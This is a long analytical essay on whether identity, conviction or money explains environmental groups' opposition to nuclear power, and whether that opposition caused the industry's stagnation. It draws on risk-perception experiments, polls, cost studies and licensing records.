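The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of all 30 items for an average year, so they weren't overestimating how many people reactors kill each year. For an especially disastrous year, however, nearly 40% expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. Federal reports had by then published worst cases well above 10,000 deaths. The experts ranked risks largely by annual deaths, while the lay groups gave weight to the potential for catastrophe.

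In later work Slovic found that two sets of qualities explained much of how people judge risks. "Dread" risks seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. "Unknown" risks are new, hard to observe and slow to show their harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, cars evoked few of these concerns, although they kill far more people than nuclear power does.

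Dread can't be the full explanation, because people don't fear all radiation equally. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, notes that the public rates nuclear power and its waste as riskier than most radiation experts do, but X-rays and radon as less risky. He attributes part of the difference to trust in whoever manages the risk. Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, trace much of the public's distrust to the government's mishandling of waste from its weapons plants.

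All of this can be explained without identity-protective cognition, in which group loyalty shapes how people judge evidence. The business club's lower ranking suggests that values may matter, but it came from only 25 people.

### Activists and experts in 1980

*Nuclear Power: The Decision Makers Speak* (Cohen and Lichter, 1983) reports answers from 274 people who shaped American nuclear policy, surveyed in October 1980. Twelve were directors of anti-nuclear activist groups, chosen from a list that included the Sierra Club, NRDC, Friends of the Earth and the Clamshell Alliance. All twelve called nuclear plants unsafe and wanted to halt development, and eight wanted to dismantle existing plants. Among outside experts, 95% supported nuclear power, and about one in eight thought its risks unacceptable.

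The activists rated most of the problems on a list of thirteen as very serious. Cohen and Lichter suggest that the activists may have worried about these problems because they opposed nuclear power, rather than the reverse. That is possible, but the activists were not equally worried about every problem. Eleven of the twelve activists were very worried about weapons proliferation, and only five about low-level waste.

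The experts weren't reliable on everything either. Half of the activists thought American energy needs would not grow by 2000, while majorities in every other group expected growth of 50% to 100%. Energy use rose by about a quarter, so the activists who expected no growth were about as close as the people who expected 50%.

Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, used surveys from the same project to argue that concern about nuclear risk was partly a stand-in for broader criticism of American society. The political scientist Charles Helm disputed this in 1988, and they replied that year in *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* The correlation between ideology and fear of reactors is easier to accept than their interpretation of it. A person who distrusts large corporations has an obvious reason to doubt a utility's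 safety claims, even if their fear of reactors isn't a substitute for criticizing capitalism.

Cohen and Lichter also concluded that empirical findings would not convince the activists, because 10 of the 12 considered moral questions very important to nuclear development. This prediction has held up fairly well for safety studies, which changed few official positions. But they were too pessimistic about evidence in general, since rising coal use later helped change NRDC's position.

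Ordinary members held more varied views than these directors. In *Social Issues and Energy Alternatives* (1980), Lindell, Earle and Perry surveyed members of 17 organisations, including environmental groups, businesses and a union. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power both thought the energy shortage extremely important, and neither favoured coal or oil, but they disagreed over what should replace them. Opponents expected a great deal from solar and wind, while supporters expected little from anything except nuclear. Opponents also saw significant risks in coal and oil.

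### Did supporters move before the groups?

The Sierra Club and Greenpeace don't seem to have published a recent poll of their members on nuclear power. Polls of Democrats, who are more likely than Republicans to share these groups' other views, are a poor but usable substitute. The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question asked.

| Poll and question | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap in points |
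|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup 2025: use nuclear energy | 46% | 74% | 28 |
| Pew 2025: build more plants | 52% | 69% | 17 |
| Pew 2026: government should encourage nuclear | 38% | 54% | 16 |
| Gallup 2026: more emphasis on nuclear | 42% | 52% | 10 |
| Gallup 2026: a plant in one's own area | 40% | 59% | 19 |
| ecoAmerica 2025: convert retired coal plants to nuclear | 77% | 77% | 0 |

The last figure comes from ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025), whose question included the premise that the converted plants could provide cleaner and more reliable energy. Few people would object on those terms, but the result suggests that Democrats' opposition is often conditional.

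Democrats have become more favourable to nuclear power since 2020. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) shows their support rising from 37% to 52%, almost the same increase as among Republicans. But Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* shows Democratic support passing 50% only four times since 1994, and never exceeding 54%, so some of the recent rise could be a recovery of earlier support. Gallup's 2025 figure leaves out independents who lean Democratic, which may explain part of the difference between the two polls.

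The Union of Concerned Scientists came to accept aid for struggling reactors in 2018, before the rise in support that Pew measured. The Sierra Club readopted its old policy in 2024, during the rise, and NRDC changed its position in 2026, after it. These dates don't show that organisations followed their supporters.

Surveys give mixed evidence of a generational change. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 50% of adults under 35 are willing to have a nuclear plant in their area, compared with 39% of those 55 and older. But Pew found that 61% of younger Republicans favored new plants, compared with 75% of older Republicans. In the same Pew survey, support differed by 30 points between men and women, much more than it did between the parties.

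*Environmentalists' Opinions on Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti, 2026) reports that 85% of Americans who "definitely" call themselves environmentalists favour nuclear energy. That figure is based on only about 190 people. Trump voters were as likely as Harris voters to be among them, so the group can't closely resemble the Sierra Club's membership.

Members of the public who oppose nuclear power are also more flexible than the firmest anti-nuclear groups. *Public Attitudes toward Clean Energy (PACE) 2023* (2023), an international survey, found that 54% of people who tended to oppose nuclear energy still wanted governments to keep existing plants running. This would make sense if they mainly object to the cost or risk of building more.

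*Nuclear Cognition* (2022) argues that opinions are this flexible because most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks, and few have strong views. Over the long run, support has followed worries about energy scarcity more closely than worries about pollution or accidents. Political leaders also signal to their followers which side to take. If this is right, most people don't tie their identity closely to the issue, and identity should matter much more among committed activists than in national polls.

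### What the experiments found

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues sort people along two scales, hierarchy–egalitarianism and individualism–communitarianism (Cultural Cognition Project, *Key Insight*). Hierarchical individualists accept differences of rank and dislike interference with markets. Egalitarian communitarians distrust both rank and markets, so the theory predicts they will readily believe that a large industry is dangerous.

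In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed about 1,500 Americans profiles of fictional scientists with elite degrees and posts. They randomly varied whether each scientist called a risk high or low, then asked participants whether he was a trustworthy expert. On climate change, the two cultural groups' answers differed by more than 50 points when the scientist called the risk low and more than 70 when he called it high. On nuclear waste, the gaps were in the predicted directions but much smaller, at roughly 20 to 30 points.

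Knowledge didn't close such gaps. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested the scientific literacy and numeracy of 1,540 Americans. Egalitarian communitarians with better scores worried more about climate change, while hierarchical individualists with better scores worried less. In both groups, people with better scores worried less about nuclear power, but the difference was larger among hierarchical individualists, so the gap widened. The nuclear result only partly supports the identity explanation, because if group loyalty alone had determined how people used their knowledge, the egalitarians with the best scores should have been the most afraid of reactors.

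Other experiments present nuclear power as a remedy for climate change. In a 2007 study, Kahan and colleagues gave people a news article about a report on global warming. Both versions of the article described the same scientific findings, but one recommended pollution controls and the other recommended more nuclear power. Hierarchists and individualists were less dismissive of the findings when the remedy was nuclear. This is good evidence that people judge facts partly by the policies attached to them, but it concerns conservatives' views of climate science, so it doesn't show that environmentalists will accept reactors to limit climate change.

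Pidgeon, Lorenzoni and Poortinga (2008) addressed that question more directly in a survey of 1,491 people in Britain. Many said they would accept new reactors if doing so helped tackle climate change, but few preferred nuclear power to renewables. The researchers called this "reluctant acceptance".

Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) tried to measure dread of nuclear power directly by asking 1,226 Americans to design a low-carbon electricity supply for 2050, with the names of the energy sources hidden from some of them. They estimated that dread made people choose about 40% less nuclear power than they would have based on its measurable risks. But a dislike of the word "nuclear" could come from either dread or group loyalty.

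### Bias or different starting beliefs?

The claim that cleverness makes partisanship worse is weaker than it looked a decade ago. In another well-known experiment, Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret data on gun control. Answers split along political lines more among people who were good with numbers than among those who weren't, apparently because the numerate people used their skill mainly when the correct answer suited their side. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on a large scale with an analysis plan fixed in advance. People still favoured answers that suited their politics, but the study found no good evidence that numerate people did so more.

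The results are also hard to interpret, as Druckman and McGrath (2019) pointed out about research on climate change. People who want the truth but start with different beliefs can respond to the same evidence just as people protecting an identity would.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that reactors are safe, and Bob thinks there is an 80% chance. A scientist they have never heard of says that reactors are safe. Each thinks it equally likely that he is competent, and right 90% of the time, or incompetent, and right half the time. By Bayes' rule, Bob should now be 60% confident that the scientist is competent, and Ann only 34%. The gap of about 25 points is similar to the one for nuclear waste in Kahan's experiment, although neither of them cares what their friends think. (The numbers are invented, so the match is a coincidence.)

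Ann should still move towards the scientist's view, from 20% to about 37%. If she instead became less convinced that reactors were safe, ordinary updating couldn't explain it in this example. Such backfires seem to be rare. Wood and Porter (2019) tested more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues and found essentially none, which suggests that most people give some weight to unwelcome facts.

Identity could still have influenced Ann's 20%. If she got that figure from friends at an anti-nuclear camp, her group shaped her conclusion even though she reasoned correctly from there. Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power: The Dynamics of Acceptability*, found a related pattern when they asked 210 students about the Diablo Canyon plant. Students tended to accept nuclear plants less the more environmentalist they were, and more the more they believed the experts who judged plants safe. Trusting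 the experts may have led students to accept the plants, or accepting the plants may have led them to trust the experts.

### How an organisation keeps its identity

An organisation can become more uniform than its recruits without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of the people an environmental group hires support nuclear power. They find the group's anti-nuclear policy awkward and leave after five years on average, while opponents stay for fifteen. Over time, supporters will make up only about an eighth of the staff. They will be even rarer among senior managers if the group promotes its longest-serving staff. The people who leave may never mention nuclear power when they resign.

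Veteran activists have more at stake than recent recruits. The best evidence comes from the civil rights movement. The sociologist Doug McAdam traced people accepted for the 1964 Freedom Summer campaign in Mississippi, and compared 212 who went with 118 who withdrew. About two decades later, those who went were still more politically active and had more ties to other activists. Occupying a reactor site was usually less dangerous than going to Mississippi, but it could have a similar effect. A veteran may take new mortality figures to mean that the most important thing she did in her youth was a mistake.

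Newcomers can inherit the position without those memories. An essay from the American Nuclear Society, which is hardly neutral, calls opposition "rote" for people who join environmentalism now. The society also reports that the Sierra Club's board split 9 to 4 over its 1974 policy, with both of the board's scientists against it. A later recruit reading the policy would not see how much of the board had dissented.

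People who dissent openly can lose their place in a group. Hugh Montefiore, a retired Anglican bishop, had been a trustee of Friends of the Earth in Britain for about twenty years when he decided in 2004 to argue publicly that climate change required more nuclear power. He learned that he could not do this and remain a trustee, so he resigned. A charity can reasonably expect its trustees to support its policies in public, but its board then loses the members most likely to ask whether a policy is still right.

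### Converts and what they can prove

Stephen Tindale, who ran Greenpeace UK in the early 2000s, later said he had opposed nuclear power mainly because of weapons proliferation. In 2009, after leaving Greenpeace, he told *The Independent* that he had changed his mind over about four years. He compared the change to a religious conversion and said that opposing nuclear power had long been an essential part of being an environmentalist, which comes close to describing it as a matter of identity. But he changed his mind because he grew more alarmed by climate change, not because of a new finding about reactor safety.

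Heather Hoff and Kristin Zaitz, who worked at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, founded Mothers for Nuclear in 2016. Both say they doubted nuclear power before they got to know the plant from the inside. Their experience there could have taught them that nuclear power was safe. But their salaries also depended on it and their colleagues believed in it, so they could have had every motive that critics attribute to anti-nuclear campaigners.

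The "Dear Greenpeace" campaign of 2023 came from people with no such history. Ia Aanstoot, an 18-year-old Swede who had joined the school climate strikes, asked Greenpeace to drop its legal challenge to European rules that count some nuclear projects as green investments. RePlanet, a pro-nuclear environmental network, backed her. She fits the prediction that a younger generation will care less about the old fights, but a few young campaigners can't show what their generation thinks.

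Her side tries to let people change their minds about nuclear power and still be environmentalists. The American Nuclear Society's *Generation Atomic to Sierra Club* describes a letter in which the pro-nuclear group Generation Atomic did the same, reminding the Club that its former president Will Siri and the photographer Ansel Adams had favoured nuclear power. This approach makes sense if identity is the obstacle. In an experiment about a vaccine, Kahan and colleagues found that people were more open to an argument when it came from someone who seemed to share their values.

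Personal testimony can't establish how common any of these motives are, because people who changed their minds are more likely to write about it than people who read the same studies and remained opposed. Gregory Jaczko, who chaired the NRC during the Fukushima accident, converted in the other direction and wrote in 2019 that nuclear power should be banned. Supporters of nuclear power tend to attribute Tindale's change to learning and Jaczko's to his politics, with little evidence of what either man was thinking.

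### Supporters have identities too

In Kahan's experiment with invented scientists, hierarchical individualists doubted the expert who called nuclear waste dangerous, and egalitarian communitarians doubted the one who called it safe. In 1980, Lindell and colleagues found a double standard among pro-nuclear members, who mildly agreed that society should take responsibility for the effects of its waste on future generations but were neutral when the waste was nuclear.

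We can test supporters the same way as opponents, by checking whether their other views fit their stated reasons. Pew Research Center found that 40% of those who favoured more plants gave clean or low-carbon power as their main reason. Anyone with that reason should also welcome wind and solar. Yet Pew's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) shows that Republican support for encouraging nuclear power has risen from 42% to 54% since 2022, while their support for encouraging wind and solar has fallen from 54% to 44%. Many Republicans must have other reasons. Reliability and independence from foreign fuel are respectable ones, but party loyalty is at least as plausible an explanation here as it is for Democrats who oppose reactors.

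The PACE survey found that right-wing voters supported nuclear power most strongly across the G7. Its report remarks that the industry's strong unions, heavy regulation and frequent state ownership ought to appeal to the left. People on both sides may have learned their side's position on nuclear power before learning much about the industry.

### Separating identity from money

A position that fits donors' loyalties usually also protects a group's income, so the most useful case would be a group whose leaders kept its position knowing that it would lose money no other donor could replace. For example, a foundation might offer Friends of the Earth $5 million a year for climate work if it stopped opposing existing reactors, and a survey of its donors might suggest that nearly all of them would keep giving if it accepted. If the group still refused, money would be a poor explanation of its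 position.

No recorded case quite matches this. The Sierra Club gave up a large sum from the gas industry after its members objected, so it can withstand a loss of funding, but that dispute was about gas. NRDC closed its nuclear programme when funders lost interest, but doing so didn't require it to accept nuclear power.

Even a clear refusal of the money wouldn't show that identity was the reason, because a group with good reasons to think reactors dangerous would refuse it too. To distinguish identity from conviction, researchers would also need to see how the group treated a factual claim that turned out to be wrong, such as an old casualty estimate. Conviction would be the better explanation if the group dropped the claim but still opposed reactors for other reasons, and identity would be the better explanation if it kept repeating the claim even when doing so lost it money.

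## Whether the groups caused the stagnation

Anti-nuclear campaigners may not be the reason nuclear power stalled, although they often say they stopped it and the industry's supporters often agree. Several other things went wrong for the industry in the same years, and utilities might have stopped ordering reactors anyway. If so, the case is evidence of how campaigners hold on to a position, but not of their power to stop a technology.

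### Demand, borrowing and bad management

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. Regulation had been tightening since about 1970 while orders were still rising, so it can't by itself explain such a sudden fall. The 1973 oil shock explains more of it, because electricity demand grew much more slowly afterward. *Who Killed Nuclear Energy and How to Revive It* (Penney, 2022), which blames environmentalists for much else, reports that demand grew by 7.3% a year from 1960 to 1973 but by only 2.2% a year from 1973 to 1982. A reactor took about ten years to plan and build. Over ten years, annual growth of 7.3% doubles demand and annual growth of 2.2% raises it by 24%, so utilities had planned for about four times as much growth as they got.

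Money also became scarce. Utilities borrowed most of the cost of a reactor, and in 1974 the New York utility Consolidated Edison frightened lenders by failing to pay a dividend. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that financial trouble delayed at least 19 reactors between September and November 1974. By the end of 1980, American banks were charging their best customers more than 20% interest.

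Cheap gas came much later. In the 1970s gas was so scarce that Congress restricted its use in new power stations, a rule it repealed in 1987. Shale drilling made gas cheap after about 2008, which helped to close old reactors and discouraged utilities from building new ones. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* describes a gas plant as essentially a bet on the future price of gas, which paid off for most of the 2010s.

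The industry also made expensive mistakes. General Electric and Westinghouse lost about $1 billion selling early plants below cost, according to Penney, so the first buyers had little idea what a reactor really cost. Manufacturers then scaled up their designs without building prototypes. In September 1981, while police were arresting some 1,900 people at a blockade of Diablo Canyon, Pacific Gas and Electric discovered that its engineers had used the wrong drawings for some of the plant's earthquake supports. The blockade lasted about two weeks, but the company lost its new licence because of the error, and the reactor didn't start until 1984.

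Poor management has continued since the protests faded. Congress offered new subsidies in 2005, and companies began building four reactors without facing anything like the protest movement of the 1970s. They abandoned two and finished the others years late and far over budget, as AIER (2026), a free-market institute, points out.

### What the cost studies found

Charles Komanoff, an energy economist who often worked for critics of the industry, published the first thorough study of American reactor costs in 1981. He found that the real cost of building a kilowatt of nuclear capacity, excluding interest, rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, while the cost for coal plants rose by 68%. Coal plants attracted much less organised opposition, so nearly half of the nuclear increase may have come from things that affected all power stations, such as labour costs. But part of the increase for coal came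 from pollution controls, which environmental groups had also demanded.

Komanoff thought regulators tightened their rules mainly because there were more reactors. If each reactor has one serious accident in 20,000 years, a country with ten reactors can expect one in 2,000 years, and a country with 200 can expect one every century. To keep the national risk from growing as reactors are added, regulators have to make each one safer. More reactors also reveal more faults. On this account, costs would have risen a good deal even without demonstrators, although groups that publicised the faults made them harder to ignore.

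In a 2016 paper, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus challenged the idea that reactors always become more expensive. They collected the costs of 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Costs nearly tripled among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell. The three concluded that nothing inherent in the technology makes costs rise. Two of them worked at the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute.

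Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that the paper left out much of the real cost. It used "overnight" costs, which are what a plant would cost if builders could finish it in one night, with no interest to pay. They also objected to including early demonstration reactors, which made costs seem to fall at first. Both criticisms are reasonable, and the first matters a lot here because much of the cost of delay is interest. But neither explains why overnight costs rose so much faster in the United States than in France. That difference suggests that American institutions mattered, but it doesn't show which ones.

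Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, rather than from reactor hardware. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of the containment building, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Workers at recent plants had been up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected. Regulation caused some of the soft costs too, since somebody has to inspect each weld and document the inspection, but the study makes it hard to attribute the whole increase to safety rules.

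None of these studies measures what the groups did. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) comes closer by comparing American states. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants didn't. Local opposition could explain this, though such states may also have had stricter officials or more expensive labour.

### How a late rule change raises the cost

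In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables. The NRC responded with stricter fire rules, which Ehrlich expected to cost about $1 million per reactor. If a plant is still being designed, engineers can comply by moving the cables in the drawings. If it is half built, the owner may have to stop work, redesign the cable routes, get the NRC's approval and tear out what is already there. Other crews who need the same rooms have to wait.

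Delay is often the most expensive part of a change to a plant under construction. Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay during construction added $10.6 million to the cost of a large reactor. A $1 million change that held up the whole plant for a month would therefore cost over ten times as much in delay as in work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 12% a year for a nearly finished reactor when a new rule requires $50 million of work that takes 18 months. The delay adds about $185 million in interest. If the utility had borrowed only $50 million when the rule arrived, the same delay would have added about $9 million. Opponents who want to make a reactor unaffordable therefore gain the most by winning late, which is why regulators who want safety at a reasonable price should settle the rules before construction starts.

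Inflation makes the cost of delays look larger than it was. Ehrlich put the cost of a month's delay before construction at $8.9 million, but $6.1 million of that was the rise in building prices, and customers' incomes were rising too. He calculated that a total delay of 18 months would raise the cost of a reactor's electricity by about 7%. That could lead a utility to choose coal when the decision was close, but it is too little to explain why utilities cancelled nearly half the reactors they had ordered.

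### What opponents did to licensing

Opponents could take part in licensing as "intervenors", who had the right to raise objections and question witnesses at public hearings. A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so intervenors had two chances to object.

Anti-nuclear groups won their most important victory in 1971, when local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland persuaded a federal appeals court that the Atomic Energy Commission had to write its own study of each reactor's environmental effects. Licensing stopped for about 18 months while the Commission changed its procedures, though the Calvert Cliffs reactors still got their licences. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) reports that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average, while applications already under review when it came took 40 and later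 ones took 33. Reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't explain the whole increase.

One lasting effect is that the NRC has to consider whether anyone needs a proposed plant's power and what the alternatives are. Bowen and Ponangi, two researchers cited in The Regulatory Review's *Why U.S. Nuclear Licensing Moves So Slowly* (2026), want to drop or shrink these parts of the review because both take a lot of work and have little value.

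To estimate how much delay intervenors caused altogether, Ehrlich first examined 24 projects that had recently received construction permits. They ran an average of ten months past the NRC's target. He attributed about six months to public participation and about six to safety and environmental questions. The two figures overlap because intervenors often raised those questions. He then examined 84 reactors under construction in August 1977, which were already 26 months late on average.

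| Reason for delay during construction | Average months per reactor | Share of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Trouble raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Regulators, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
| Labour and materials | 2.0 | 8% |
| Unknown | 2.3 | 9% |

The NRC accounted for only about two of the five months in the third row, and courts and voters caused the rest. Campaigners could do more harm to a reactor's finances through ballot measures than through hearings. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction, and the Union Electric Company had to postpone its two Callaway reactors.

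Utilities gave similar reasons when federal officials surveyed them. In *Reasons for Delay in Powerplant Licensing and Construction*, Messing (1978) counted how often they gave each reason for delays to large coal and nuclear plants between 1967 and 1976. They cited problems with equipment suppliers 154 times, labour problems 142 times, regulation 51 times and legal challenges 16 times. Messing worked for an environmental group, but the answers came from utilities, which had an incentive to blame their opponents. However, his count gives a one-week strike the same weight as a two-year lawsuit.

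The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued the opposite at about the same time in *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)*. It claimed that a reactor took 12 to 15 years to build and that regulation took up the vast majority of that time. Ehrlich's figures don't support this. He put the total at 10 to 11 years, including about three for the construction permit. But the Foundation's point about Canada was stronger, since builders there could finish a more complex design in six years.

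Intervenors rarely won arguments at hearings. Linda Cohen examined the objections in construction permit cases for her 1979 thesis, and Benson summarises her results. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and accepted only four major ones. Yet cases in which intervenors questioned a plant's ability to prevent or contain accidents took about 11 months longer than others begun in the same year. Procedural objections made no measurable difference to the length of a case. Cohen concluded that the NRC's staff were uncertain about safety and needed time to work through serious questions. If so, the intervenors had mostly picked plants with real problems, and some of the 11-month delay would have happened without them.

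State governments became more formidable opponents than the groups. Benson counted the documents each state filed in licensing cases. Where a state's filings were one standard deviation higher, the operating licence took about 9% longer, or roughly four months on a 46-month review. Among the 43 reactors whose owners applied for operating licences in 1975 or later, the difference was 31%. Liberal states filed far more than conservative ones, but only after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Benson warns that his method can't establish cause, and a state might file more because a review is taking longer. If the link is causal, the groups' greatest effect on licensing may have come from persuading governors and attorneys general.

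Protests may also have cost utilities money by influencing the state commissions that decide how much profit a utility may earn. A 2021 study by Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, cited by Benson, found that commissions allowed utilities lower returns after protests near their reactors. But some campaigners doubt that they mattered. Terry Lodge, an anti-nuclear lawyer in Ohio, said that he and his allies were "gnats flying around the giant's head" and that the industry collapsed under its own weight.

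### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Three Mile Island came too late to cause the collapse in American reactor orders, which had happened by 1975. After the accident, support for building more plants fell from about 60% of Americans to about 45%. The accident also affected the reactors still under construction. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980 while it looked for the causes, and the new rules that followed applied to dozens of reactors that were already partly built.

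One of those rules gave opponents something close to a veto. The NRC began to require workable plans for evacuating the area around a plant, which in practice needed the help of state and local officials. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided that the area around the Shoreham reactor could not be evacuated and refused to take part. The utility had finished the reactor at a cost of nearly $6 billion, but in 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar, and the reactor never ran commercially. Massachusetts used the same tactic against Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. Seabrook's first reactor opened in 1990, but only after its main owner had gone bankrupt.

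Without organised opposition, Shoreham would plainly have had a working reactor. But the opposition succeeded only with the help of the accident, a new federal rule and a sympathetic governor, and few other plants faced all three. In 1984 OTA, the office that advised Congress on technology, judged that no utility would seriously consider ordering a reactor. It examined slow demand growth, cost, regulation, public acceptance and the quality of utility management, and didn't single out the opposition.

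Chernobyl had its greatest political effect in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power by large majorities in 1987 and had closed all four of their reactors by 1990. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) measured the effect across 34 countries. In those that were already democracies, growth in the number of operating reactors slowed after 1986 by about 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year. In the other countries, the change was between zero and 0.3.

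The number of operating reactors is a poor measure of Chernobyl's effect. Whether a reactor opened in 1990 reflects a decision made in the 1970s, so American growth was bound to stop once utilities had finished their old orders, even without the accident. The draft also claims that the American total stopped growing after Chernobyl. It gives 90 reactors for 1985, but the US Energy Information Administration counted 112 operable reactors at the end of 1990. The accident surely discouraged some governments from ordering more reactors, but the draft probably attributes to it a slowdown that had largely begun before 1986.

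Makarin and colleagues blame fossil fuel interests for much of the political reaction to Chernobyl. They studied votes in Congress from 1979 to 2014 and found that money from fossil fuel companies was associated with fewer votes for nuclear power after the accident, but not before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against nuclear power more often after the accident. An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), adds that the slowdown in democracies was stronger where fossil fuel reserves were large. The evidence that oil and gas companies paid environmental groups to oppose nuclear power is weak, but the companies did not need to if they could influence politicians directly. Any votes they won this way reduce the groups' share of responsibility for the stagnation.

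### Why France built its reactors anyway

France had large protests too, but the government kept building reactors. In July 1977, tens of thousands marched on a reactor site at Creys-Malville, near Lyon, and a police grenade killed one of them.

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered an explanation in 1986 after comparing four countries with strong anti-nuclear movements. He looked at how easily outsiders could influence policy in each country and how well each government could carry out its policies.

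| Country | Open to protesters? | Able to carry out its policy? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes | More than 50 reactors built |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Twelve reactors finished, then a planned halt after a 1980 referendum |
| United States | Yes | No | Long delays and many cancellations |
| West Germany | No | No | Fights at building sites and in court, then stalemate |

The French government announced its main building programme in 1974 without a debate in parliament (AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation*, 2023). The state owned the only large utility, and opponents had no equivalent of the American licensing hearings or state commissions. Their main success was at Plogoff in Brittany, where François Mitterrand cancelled a planned plant after winning the presidency in 1981. American opponents had many more places to apply pressure, and if they lost in one,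 they could try another.

Kitschelt's account fits the four countries well, but it is easy to find an account that fits only four cases. France also had little coal, oil or gas of its own, so its government had a stronger reason to persist. Benson's 2021 dissertation, *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power*, tested a related idea on reactors worldwide. Construction took longer in countries where regional and local governments had more power, even after he allowed for differences in design. The result did not hold up in some of his checks, and he couldn't rule out design differences that his data didn't capture.

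France's experience is a reason not to give protesters too much credit for the stagnation in other countries. Its anti-nuclear movement was weak, yet the country connected no new reactor between 1999 and 2024, largely because it already had more nuclear capacity than it needed. Every rich country would probably have paused construction to some extent once growth in electricity demand slowed.

An owner who has already paid for a reactor usually wants to keep running it, so the German phase-out is much better evidence of the movement's power than the end of reactor construction there. Local opponents of a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s helped to create a national movement and then the Green party, which entered government in 1998 and negotiated a slow phase-out. Angela Merkel's government relaxed the phase-out in 2010, then reversed itself within months when the Fukushima accident set off huge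 protests. It is hard to imagine this happening without the movement, since the accident was in Japan and most countries with reactors kept them.

AI Impacts, a research group that studied the case for lessons about AI, thinks American groups never beat nuclear power directly in national politics. It attributes the high cost of American reactors to NRC rules, especially those that changed during construction. It says it can't tell whether activists deliberately caused this.

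### The harm from lost nuclear power

Estimates of the harm depend mostly on what people think would have generated the electricity instead.

| Estimate | Result | What replaced nuclear power, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen (2013) | Reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide, 1971–2009 | Almost entirely coal |
| Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) | Closing about half of Germany's nuclear capacity caused 1,100 deaths a year | Mostly coal plants and imports, estimated from market data |
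| AI Impacts | 2,000 or 20,000 extra deaths a year in the United States | Gas or coal, for a fifth of the country's electricity |
| Makarin and colleagues | 318 million years of life lost worldwide since 1986 | More air pollution, because reactor numbers grew more slowly after Chernobyl |

Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated the benefit of reactors that ran, so their total doesn't measure the harm from not building more. They estimated that in future decades nuclear power would prevent 420,000 deaths if it replaced gas and about 7 million if it replaced coal.

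The German estimate by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha is the most convincing, because they looked at which plants increased their output after the closures. It is also consistent with a rough calculation. At the usual 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 1,100 deaths a year correspond to 44 terawatt-hours, and Germany's annual nuclear output fell by about 43 between 2010 and 2013. According to AI Impacts, the economists put the benefits of closure, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, at only about $0.2 billion a year. Closure raised the cost of generating electricity by $1.6 billion a year, not counting deaths or carbon. The deaths should have declined later as wind and solar power replaced coal.

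The American figure from AI Impacts assumes that better regulation would have made nuclear power about $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. That is possible, given what South Korea pays, but nobody has shown that the United States could build nuclear plants at Korean prices.

The largest estimate is too high to believe. Makarin and colleagues attribute 141 million of the lost years to the United States, or about 3.7 million a year. If each death from air pollution costs ten years of life, that is roughly 370,000 American deaths a year. Henneman and colleagues (2023) in *Science* attributed a total of 460,000 deaths among older Americans to coal plants from 1999 to 2020. In their draft, Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take their figure literally.

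A smaller calculation gives a better idea of how many deaths the groups might be responsible for. Suppose they prevented ten large reactors that would have replaced coal. Those reactors would have produced about 79 terawatt-hours a year, and generating that much electricity from coal would have killed about 2,000 people a year. If the reactors would have replaced gas, the number of deaths is about 240 a year. If the country didn't need the electricity, which was often true in the late 1970s, the number is close to zero.

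### What opponents did for safety

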